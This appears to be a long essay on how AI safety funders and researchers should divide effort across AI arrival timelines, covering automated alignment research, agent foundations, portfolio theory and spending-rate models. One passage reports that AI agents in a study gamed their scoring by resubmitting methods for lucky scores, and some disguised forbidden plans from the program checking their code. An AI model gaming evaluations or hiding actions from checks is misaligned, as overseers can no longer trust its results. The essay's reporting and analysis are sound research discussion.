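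Some work can't be sped up, however capable the AI is. The commenter avturchin gives the example of ageing research, which many people dismiss because they expect AI to solve ageing. Much of that research is collecting data about very slow processes, and AI systems will need the data. In AI safety, the closest equivalent is probably training people.

Fast automated research would also reduce the value of slow human projects in scenarios where transformative AI arrives late. If AI systems in 2033 can do in a month what took a team from 2027 to 2033, the team's work was largely unnecessary, even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2045.

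### Evidence from well-specified problems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could fix faults in other models. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Each of ten experiments targeted one fault in a small open model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

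Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about thirty minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the method on three to five safety tests by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. If the method left any test unimproved, its overall score was zero. The agents read one another's results and tried again. They never saw the test questions, and they did not know about one additional test.

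In all ten experiments, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on that hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

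Sixty further runs bear more directly on Nesov's argument. In half of them the agents started from one researcher's idea, and in the other half they chose their own direction, but the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that one more human idea adds little. It doesn't show that earlier human research is useless, because every run began with the same survey of published work. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from an experiment on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. This is weak evidence, with only one run of each kind, but it fits Nesov's claim that accumulated research helps the AI systems that inherit it.

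The published research also narrowed what the agents tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, extending an approach from 2023. So existing work does steer automated researchers, as Nesov expects. Charbel-Raphaël's fear also looks reasonable, because a prominent but mistaken approach would steer them too. On two of the faults, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it scored better, but a theory of agents has no score from which automated researchers could learn of their mistake so quickly.

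OpenAI's October release covered problems that are well specified in a different way, since a mathematical statement is either provable or not. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the 722 released manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, so dividing 372 by 4,000 gives only a rough idea of the success rate.

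Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs may contain serious errors.

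Even with a fair number of mistakes, this is strong evidence that AI systems can finish mathematical work once somebody has stated the problem. It is weaker evidence that they can choose problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they seem too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can also find questions it can answer, but that is easier than finding the questions a safety theory needs.

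### Evidence from open-ended questions

Kirgis and colleagues studied research in which the agent has to decide what would count as a good answer. For each of two unpublished AI papers, they gave the central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, GPUs and full web access. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

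They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into problems. The first agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small or artificial tests, though it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

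The study's sample was only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A second run on the detector question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. The result describes the models of mid-2026, and the team plans to repeat the work with newer ones.

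Agent foundations looks more like these questions than like the October mathematics, because researchers in the field are still looking for the right definitions. But the study doesn't show that a hand-off would fail. The agents started with only the question, deliberately without hints about promising paths. If agents begin where human experts began and then get stuck, a record of what the experts tried next might be what they need.

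*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by giving AI agents the notes, meeting records and code from a completed research project, up to some point before the end, and comparing how well agents and humans continue it. A funder considering a slow project because of its hand-off value would learn a lot from the result.

### Errors that nobody notices

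Several people who replied to Vladimir_Nesov doubted that anyone could trust AI systems to do alignment research. Haiku expects the systems to be misaligned. Kabir Kumar thinks the argument wrongly assumes that AI capable of this research will have few goals of its own. TAG replied that current systems already have few goals of their own.

Chen and colleagues found that current agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a lucky score, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that checked its code. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Neither study involved a model that was trying hard to avoid detection, so the results don't show what a determined saboteur would do.

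Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if every AI system is trying to help. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, while judging what an experiment implies about a future AI system is fuzzy, and people often judge such things badly. Training AI systems on human approval teaches them to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, but not the ones that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, and produce more work than anyone can read carefully.

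Their errors can also be correlated. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of test and a dangerous one passes half the time. Ten independent passes are then 1,024 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. But if all ten tests rely on one theoretical assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and a dangerous model would pass every test if it were false, the ratio falls to about 5. A handed-off theory could easily become such a shared assumption, with hundreds of AI-written papers built on it.

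These problems partly support having humans do research before handing it off to AI systems. People who spent years developing a theory have some chance of noticing when an AI system takes it in a wrong direction, but much less chance with a theory that AI systems invented from scratch. A commenter called Mis-Understandings concluded that if AI help is coming soon, researchers should focus on finding out whether an approach can work at all and on building ways to verify it.

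### Preparing research for a hand-off

The evidence suggests four things that a research group can prepare.

The problem needs a precise statement, including what a positive answer and a negative answer would have to show. The second agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues tried a few detection methods without success and concluded that none could work. A statement of what would show the task to be impossible would have made clear that a few failures were not enough. Mathematicians already have a good format for this in the public website of Paul Erdős's open problems, where people post partial progress on the problems' pages. Quanta Magazine describes one mathematician, van Doorn, adding his progress to the page for Problem 1102, which concerns sets of whole numbers with no repeated prime factors.

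The group should record its dead ends, including how strong each test was, why the approach failed and what would justify trying it again. Papers rarely mention dead ends, and OpenAI did not publish the problems its model failed to solve, though Sutherland thinks it should. A note that an approach "didn't work", with no further detail, could do harm, because the agents in the study were already too quick to treat failure in a weak test as final.

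A long argument should consist of claims that someone can check separately, with a list of which claims depend on which. OpenAI could trace a sign error to three manuscripts because the dependencies were clear. In a theory written as one continuous essay, a similar mistake might go unnoticed for years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* uses only open problems whose solutions a computer can check, since reviewing mathematical papers takes a lot of work and human reviewers make mistakes. Safety researchers can't limit themselves to such problems, but they can separate the parts a computer could check from the parts that need judgement.

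The hardest thing to prepare is a group of people who can judge the results. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. If an expert took a week to read each of the 722 manuscripts, one person would need about fourteen years to read them all. Agent foundations has far fewer experts than mathematics. AI reviewers could help, since they found many of the same faults as the human graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. But both papers in that study were bad, so it doesn't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

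A group can test its preparation now by giving its notes to a current AI system and asking it to continue the research. This costs a few thousand dollars at the budgets Kirgis and colleagues used. If the system misreads the problem or repeats a recorded dead end, the group knows what to rewrite. The group can repeat the test with each new generation of models. The notes can also serve as records for people who join the programme later.

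### An example from agent foundations

One problem in agent foundations is how an AI system could justify trusting a more capable successor that it builds. In the simplest version, the system reasons from a fixed set of axioms, T, which includes basic arithmetic. It takes an action only after proving from T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The successor will think of actions that the first system can't foresee, so the first system wants a general guarantee that, for every action a,

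if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

A system that relies on proofs in T that its own actions are safe can't use T to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. To approve it, T would have to prove, for every action a, that if T proves a is safe, then a is safe. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ itself. If φ is the statement that a is safe, this means T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, which sound axioms can't do.

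A researcher could leave a note asking future AI systems to find out how an agent can trust its successor. An automated researcher might well try a few definitions, fail, and report that trust is impossible. It would be better to ask for a rule for approving actions that meets three conditions: an agent that follows the rule can approve a successor that also follows it, this can continue for any number of generations, and no agent in the chain breaks a stated safety condition. Agents that do nothing except build the next agent would still meet all three conditions, so the researcher also has to require a minimum level of performance on some listed tasks.

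It should then describe the obvious dead end. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the statement that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same statement about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five generations the chain reaches T₀, and none of the added statements are left to justify another successor. The construction works, but each generation can prove less than the one before. This approach would be worth revisiting if someone needed only a small, known number of generations. Another direction is still open, because Löb's theorem is about proof and so doesn't directly rule out an agent that merely considers its successor very likely to be right.

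A computer could check most of the intermediate claims, such as how many generations the chain lasts or whether a new rule meets the conditions. This part resembles the mathematics in OpenAI's October release, and the best AI systems of 2026 could probably make progress on it.

A proof checker can't be used to determine whether the problem is worth solving. Companies build AI systems from neural networks, which act without first finding a proof. If the proof-seeking agent is a poor model of such systems, automated researchers could produce hundreds of correct theorems that don't make anyone safer, which is what Charbel-Raphaël feared. The note should therefore also include what would count against the whole approach, for example if nobody can translate the safety condition into something measurable in a real model after serious attempts. A team with four years before a hand-off should spend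 most of them on that translation and on choosing the conditions, and leave most of the lemmas to later AI systems.

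## Dividing money and people across horizons

A funder who has allowed for leverage, deadlines and hand-offs can rank projects by expected value. That ranking alone doesn't justify splitting a budget, because the funder could give everything to the top project.

### Why an altruistic funder spreads effort

Investors diversify because they dislike large swings in their wealth. Splitting money between two shares with the same expected return doesn't raise that return, but it makes a disastrous year less likely. A funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe gains little from this kind of safety. If one set of grants gives a 21% chance of success and a steadier-looking set gives 20%, the funder should choose the first.

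Spreading effort makes sense for this funder only if it raises the chance of success, which it can do partly because each area has diminishing returns. The first million dollars in an area funds its best researchers and clearest experiments, and the fiftieth million funds weaker ones, so at some point the next million would do more in another area. Spreading effort also helps because nobody knows in advance which approach will work.

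Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, showed why uncertainty alone can be enough to justify funding more than one project. Society uses only the best answer to a research problem, so two teams with results x₁ and x₂ are together worth max(x₁, x₂), not x₁ + x₂. Suppose each of two projects has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30% and the second project adds nothing. If only one of the two approaches can be right, the chance is 60%, and Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research is sometimes like this. Their main argument assumes that society is indifferent to risk.

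The economist Richard Nelson had worked on a similar question for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended running several projects side by side in the early, cheap stages of development, provided that those stages substantially reduce uncertainty. The case is clearest when the technical advance is large, the best route is very uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

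When early stages are cheap, trying several approaches at once costs little more than trying them one at a time. In an invented example, each of five approaches has a 20% chance of being workable, a $1m first stage shows whether it is, and finishing a workable one costs $20m. Trying them one at a time costs $25m per success on average. Trying all five together costs about $27m per success, and the funder learns whether any are workable after one stage instead of up to five. If the first stage also cost $20m, trying all five together would cost about 40% more per success than trying them one at a time.

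Slow safety research meets most of Nelson's conditions. The advances it seeks are large, the route is uncertain, and two theorists cost little. But after two years of agent foundations research, a funder may still be almost as unsure whether the approach works. Parallel theory projects are therefore a better investment if each has an early stage that could show its approach is mistaken.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should divide its people between a more promising method and a less promising one. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography is more likely to work than building models by guesswork, so they all use it. They never find the structure, because only model building would have worked.

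In Kitcher's simplest version, n people working on method i succeed with probability Pᵢ × (1 − e^(−kn)). Pᵢ is the method's chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to more people. If there are N people and at most one method can work, the best number to put on method 1 is

n₁ = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k.

The community should split whenever kN is greater than ln(P₁/P₂), so a field should diversify more as it grows. With 100 researchers, k = 0.05, and methods with limits of 50% and 20%, the best split puts 59 researchers on the better method and 41 on the other. This gives a 65% chance of success, compared with 50% if everyone uses the better method. With only ten researchers, all of them should use the better method.

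Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If each method needs 60 people to reach its full chance of success and the field has 50, everyone should work on the better one. This is a reason not to give small grants to ten slow programmes, because none of them could then hire enough people to make much progress.

### How different the bets really are

These gains shrink if projects fail for the same reason. If a funder backs ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose all ten depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 20% chance of success if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 45%. If the funder instead puts five projects on the assumption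 and five on its opposite, the chance is 67%.

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) used this reasoning to argue that research teams should cover different assumptions. One assumption is how similar future AI will be to current systems. Researchers who expect it to be very similar tend to run experiments on today's systems, while others tend to derive safety properties from first principles. Other assumptions concern how abstractly to approach a problem, whether to specify a goal directly or have the AI learn it from data, and whether advanced AI will be one unified agent or many separately trained parts.

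Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for agent foundations. Its research was controversial but useful to the field, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She suggested that grantmakers keep bringing in people from different backgrounds, perhaps by holding a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check.

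Her list also shows that a funder can spread money over all the assumptions anyone has listed and still miss the one that matters. She drew heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and named evolution strategies and modular systems as neglected possibilities. She didn't mention language models, which became the main subject of the field within a few years.

Researchers also have reasons to choose similar projects. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two teams compete and the winner gets all the credit. If one team moves to a more unusual approach, it becomes more likely that exactly one of them succeeds. The team considers its own chance of being the one that succeeds, but ignores the benefit to its rival. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". Their model has only two identical teams, so it provides little evidence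 about the size of the effect.

Kitcher was more hopeful about ambition, because a scientist who wants a prize may prefer a less crowded method. In the example with 100 researchers, if all of them care only about winning, about 79 choose the better method and 21 the worse. This gives a 62% chance of success, close to the best possible 65%. Competition produces some diversity, though less than the community needs. In the version where a method needs a minimum number of people, one person who leaves the popular method achieves nothing, but a laboratory director can move a whole group. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and its successors, attributes many of the benefits of divided labour to differences between researchers.

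Research bets on different AI arrival dates have an advantage over most portfolios because the arrival date alone can't make them all fail. But they may depend on the same companies, small community and funding sources, so they could still fail together.

Money is probably the most serious of these. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that a new wave of funding, which she put at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the valuations or revenue of leading AI companies fell by about 80% within two years. He suspects that several of the largest safety funders are heavily exposed. One person he consulted reported an AI-generated estimate of a 10% chance of such a crash and would have guessed higher.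 Another wondered whether the crash would matter, since money might be worth much less in that world.

### An allocation between three scenarios

A funder can combine diminishing returns and uncertainty about dates in a small model. The early scenario means arrival within 5 years, the middle one means 5 to 20 years, and the late one means after 20 years. The funder chooses how much to spend on each, x, to maximise the sum of

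w × ln(a + x),

where w is the scenario's weight and a is what everyone else will have spent on it by the time AI arrives. The logarithm comes from the model of problems of unknown difficulty. The weights are the probabilities in the illustrative distribution for December 2026, and the amounts for other people's spending are invented.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, w | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
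| Others' spending, a | $100m | $300m | $900m |
| Value of the first $1m, w/a | 0.0035 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| A $100m funder gives | $100m | 0 | 0 |
| A $300m funder gives | $206m | $94m | 0 |
| A $1bn funder gives | $512.5m | $487.5m | 0 |

The funder gives each dollar to the scenario where it adds most. At first that is the early scenario, where an extra $1m adds 0.35/(100 + x) once the funder has given $x million. This stays above the middle scenario's 0.0015 until the funder has given early work $133m. A $100m funder therefore gives everything to early work. A $300m funder gives it the first $133m, then divides the remaining $167m between the two scenarios so that an extra dollar adds the same in both.

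The middle scenario's $94m can pay for ten-year programmes, because one that starts now finishes a third of the way through that scenario's period. Slow research can therefore still be funded even if the late scenario gets nothing.

Some wrong splits are much worse than others. If the $300m funder gives everything to early work, it gets 94% of the benefit of the best split. Dividing the money in proportion to the three probabilities gets only 84%, because this method doesn't account for what other people will spend. Dividing it into equal thirds gets 76%, and giving everything to late work gets 11%.

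Late work is worth funding only if a dollar now does as much as about five dollars of later spending for the $300m funder, or about eight for the $100m funder. Ordinary research is unlikely to meet that standard. A training programme might, but if its benefits grew at 21% a year, the estimated growth rate of the field's staff, they would take over eight years to grow fivefold. Research that must go through many stages in order could also qualify, because money spent in 2045 can't make up for starting late.

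Spending on the late scenario looks more valuable if other funding for it could collapse. The $900m figure depends on money continuing to arrive, but a long delay in AI progress is also when AI companies would be most likely to lose value. Suppose that, given late arrival, there is a 50% chance that a crash leaves others spending only $180m. Averaging 1/a rather than a, as the model requires, triples the value of the first dollar. A dollar spent now then needs to achieve only as much as about 1.7 dollars spent later. A funder worried about a crash can also keep part of its reserves in assets that don't depend on AI companies.

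The split also depends on the value of success, which is higher for 2035 than for 2027 by Forethought's estimates. If success is worth 1.4 times as much in the middle scenario as in the early one, the $100m funder moves about $21m to the middle scenario, and the $300m funder splits its money evenly.

The strongest reason to concentrate on early work is that it may stay useful later, but the model treats money for one scenario as worthless in the others. Suppose instead that early-focused work keeps half its value in the middle scenario, and middle-focused work keeps a fifth of its value in the early one (the same invented fractions as in the earlier comparison of leverage). The $300m funder should then give everything to early work, and only a funder with more than about $720m should split its budget. A funder who thinks today's monitoring methods will still help in 2040 can therefore reasonably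 reject the $94m for the middle scenario, though one who expects a different kind of AI by then should keep it.

### Specialists in a diversified field

Three $100m funders can produce the same division as one $300m funder. If two give everything to early work and the third gives $94m to the middle scenario and $6m to early work, their combined portfolio is balanced even though none of their individual portfolios is. The absence of slow research from one funder's grants therefore doesn't show that the field neglects it.

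Coordination between funders matters more as total funding grows. If each of the three funders ignored what the others were doing, each would calculate that early work is the best use of its money and spend all of it there. This would lose only 6% of the benefit. With ten such funders, the loss would be 21%, because $1bn would go to early work and nothing to the middle scenario.

Specialising matters even more for people, since they differ in what they do well. Suppose that in a year an experimenter can produce either ten units of early work or two of theory, and a theorist can produce either four units of early work or six of theory. If both split their time equally, together they produce seven units of early work and four of theory. If each specialises in what they do best, they produce ten and six. One person's labour is also too small to change the returns in a whole field, so diminishing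 returns give an individual no reason to split their time.

The right specialism depends partly on how quickly someone's advantage will fade. That supports Delaney's advice that people in AI companies and government focus on early arrival, since their influence may disappear when the company falls behind or the government changes. Experimenters who already know current models should also focus on early arrival. Experienced theorists should move to quick work only if it is clearly better, even after counting what they would lose by changing fields. Students preparing for later dates do best with skills useful in several scenarios, such as statistics, programming or managing people.

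Anyone joining a neglected slow field should also check whether it has enough people to make progress. Kitcher's model suggests joining an existing group or moving with colleagues, since a lone researcher may not achieve anything.

Grantmaking is short of people. In May 2026, the AI teams at Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in their first year. Without that hire, they said, the money would usually go unspent for another year. One commenter had understood that candidates needed about six years' experience. A member of staff replied that generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university, but that the organisation also needs experienced managers to supervise them. Another commenter pointed out that the recent graduates named as examples had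 all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

The same discussion shows how funders can misread one another. The first commenter, who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each use another $10m and asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to find them. The reply was that an organisation might want money from other sources, might have good uses for money that fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, or might be waiting for a review. In some cases the grantmakers also knew something discouraging. Another commenter suggested telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to each applicant.

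Funders could coordinate better by following a few rules.

1. Large funders should publish how much they expect to spend on each scenario, including in later years. Smaller funders can't calculate the value of their own grants without that figure.
2. A funder that declines a good project should tell other funders why, when the applicant agrees. "We had no time to review it" is a reason for someone else to look, while "we know of a serious problem" is a reason for caution.
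3. Small funders should look for work that a large funder can't or won't support. Suppose a donor adds $50m to early work and the $300m funder responds by moving $28m of its own money to the middle scenario. The donor has then added only $22m to early work.
4. If the large funder is too short of staff to respond, small funders can do more good by making ordinary grants quickly.

Funders could divide responsibility for short and long time horizons, much as they already specialise in other ways. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the platform Manifund can make grants within days and lets regrantors decide independently. Another fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects.

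### How fast to spend

A funder also has to choose how much to keep for later. In the illustrative distribution, transformative AI has about a 9% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years if it hasn't arrived already. Money that is useful only before it arrives must therefore grow by about 10% a year to keep its expected value. Diminishing returns are still a reason to spread the spending over several years, because the field can't use all the money well at once.

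Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this choice in more detail. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over the people developing AI, and the rest earns a return. The stocks of research and influence determine how prepared the world is. Preparedness then determines the chance of success, Q(t), through an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise

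U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and d is a yearly discount for other disasters. With their best guesses, the funder should spend the following shares of its capital each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030. The essay gives slightly different figures in different places for the hard problem.

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
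|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, the community was spending at most 3%. The illustrative distribution has a median seven to eight years after December 2026, about as far away as 2030 was in 2022, so the first column is the closest match.

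These rates depend on the assumptions that capital growth starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5% within ten years, that influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, and that research loses only about 3% of its value a year. Slower capital growth lowers the best spending rate. A richer funder spends a larger share because it can quickly reach the steep part of the success curve, while a poorer one saves until it can.

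The model has around 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose the estimates and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he later replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and ran many simulations, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. Those results support spending faster than the community did in 2022 but give little support to a rate of 35%.

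Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it barely included research funded by other people. If outsiders will do most of the work anyway, the funder's schedule makes little difference. This matters most for late arrival, when outsiders have longer to contribute.

They also used the model to ask when a funder who expects early arrival should save for a late one. In the model, this was rarely the best choice. Saving made sense when the chance of success was very low at first but rose steeply past a level of preparation that the funder could reach within a few decades. The discount rate also had to be low, and influence had to stay affordable or matter little. Spending fast despite expecting late arrival made sense when research couldn't replace influence and influence was about to become expensive or lose its value.

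The assumption of steady growth soon looked optimistic. Cook counted $32.3 billion as the effective altruism community's wealth, and more than half of it belonged to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed the month after the essay came out. The model didn't allow for such a sudden loss, though the later simulations let capital fall.

Dickens's model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives lower rates. It assumes that safety requires an unknown amount of research, and that humanity survives if funders have paid for enough by the time AGI arrives. Otherwise, everyone dies. Both the arrival date and the amount of research needed follow log-normal distributions, which have long right-hand tails. Funders choose once per decade how much to spend.

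If the median arrival date is 2050, the funder's spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% a year afterwards. If it is 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

The biggest reason for these lower rates is probably that Dickens values money left over after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer do not. An earlier draft of his model also ignored leftover money, and its results had funders spending a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. Before adopting either set of rates, a funder should therefore decide whether its money would still do any good after transformative AI. Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly, but organisations need years to hire and train people, which is a reason to start spending earlier.

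People can't save their labour as they save money, but they can use it to recruit and train others. When a commenter asked about this, Dickens ran the model with invented figures for labour. He assumed that the field has 1% of the labour it needs, that training increases labour by 20% a year, and that the median arrival date is 2050. The result was that everyone should work on training until 2050, though he wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly. It is also poor advice for anyone whose median is in the 2030s, since waiting that long would leave little time for research.

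### What large funders have said since 2025

Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, has greatly increased its funding. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351m in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352m in August alone.

The head of this programme gives two reasons: many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and much more philanthropic money may arrive soon. Organisations need time to grow before they can use that money well, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. The second reason would apply even if transformative AI arrived late.

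Coefficient Giving, a funder, also describes a division of labour among its AI teams. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team to work out what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across possible arrival dates. The head of the programme thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive. The organisation doesn't say how much money goes to each horizon.

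Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple say they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can. In late 2025, Moskovitz's personal fortune and the foundation together held about $21 billion. Giving $1 billion a year to AI safety is about 5% of that. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of the money was for AI, which would make that yearly amount at most 29% of the AI share. Their complaint that funders spend too slowly therefore no longer clearly applies to the largest funder.

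Some funders are also giving faster outside AI because they expect new money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are giving faster to global health so that future donors will also have good projects to fund. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, Coefficient Giving has halved its required cost-effectiveness from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark. It acknowledges that much of the money it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets".

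The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has been less specific. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that in March it promised $1 billion over the next year, after an earlier pledge of $25 billion with no time frame. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values its stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, so the $1 billion is less than 1% of its wealth. Only part of the $1 billion is for AI safety, since the grants also cover health research and the effects of AI on jobs. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats. Neither report describes a policy on early and late arrival.

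A funder can give quickly and still support long projects. Coefficient Giving approved $10m for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that brings leading mathematicians into AI safety, only 12 days after first speaking to him. It also gave $160m to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. But as its grantmakers' forecasts shortened, they put more effort into creating organisations to fill particular gaps. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so they closed an open call for proposals to free up time for it. A researcher with an unusual ten-year idea may now have to wait for a grantmaker to notice it. Existing organisations can get support for several years, but not for ten. A recent recommendation for Redwood Research covers two years, and one for Epoch AI covers three.

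## Setting up a research programme meant to last ten years

Few funders commit money for ten years, so most long programmes depend on a series of shorter grants. A team that needs five consecutive two-year grants, with an 80% chance of each renewal, has a 41% chance of being funded through year ten. In the illustrative distribution, there is a 40% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then, so the team has about a 16% chance of finishing before it arrives. If the funder instead holds a single review at year five, with the same 80% chance of passing, that chance doubles to 32%, without any new information about when AI will arrive.

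### Why early reviews discourage exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) shows how to pay someone to try new things. In its model, an agent works for two periods and can use a conventional method, which succeeds with a known probability p, use a new method, whose probability of success q is unknown, or do very little. The agent's initial estimate of q is below p, but it rises above p if the new method succeeds once. Exploring means trying the new method, keeping it if it works and returning to the conventional one if it doesn't.

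Suppose the conventional method has a 50% chance of producing a useful result in each two-year stage. The new method has a 25% chance of being very good, with a 90% success rate, and is otherwise poor, with a 10% rate, so its average success rate is 30%. If the new method succeeds in the first stage, the team's estimate of its chance in the next stage rises to 70%. A team that tries the new method in the first stage and then sticks with whichever method looks better therefore succeeds in 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50%, or 56%, of later stages. Compared with using the conventional method throughout, this lowers expected successes by 0.20 in the first stage and raises them by 0.06 in each later stage. Exploring therefore produces fewer expected successes over two stages but slightly more over five stages, or ten years, with 2.54 against 2.50.

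Now suppose the funder renews only teams that had a result by year two. A team using the conventional method has a 50% chance of renewal and an exploring team has 30%, so a team that wants to keep its jobs won't explore. If the funder instead guarantees all five stages and rewards only the result of the last one, exploring gives a 56% chance of the reward and the conventional method gives 50%. The reward is needed to give the team a reason to work, since doing nothing gives no chance of earning it. The team must also find out whether its first attempt worked, because otherwise it would have no reason to switch methods and its chance would stay at 30%.

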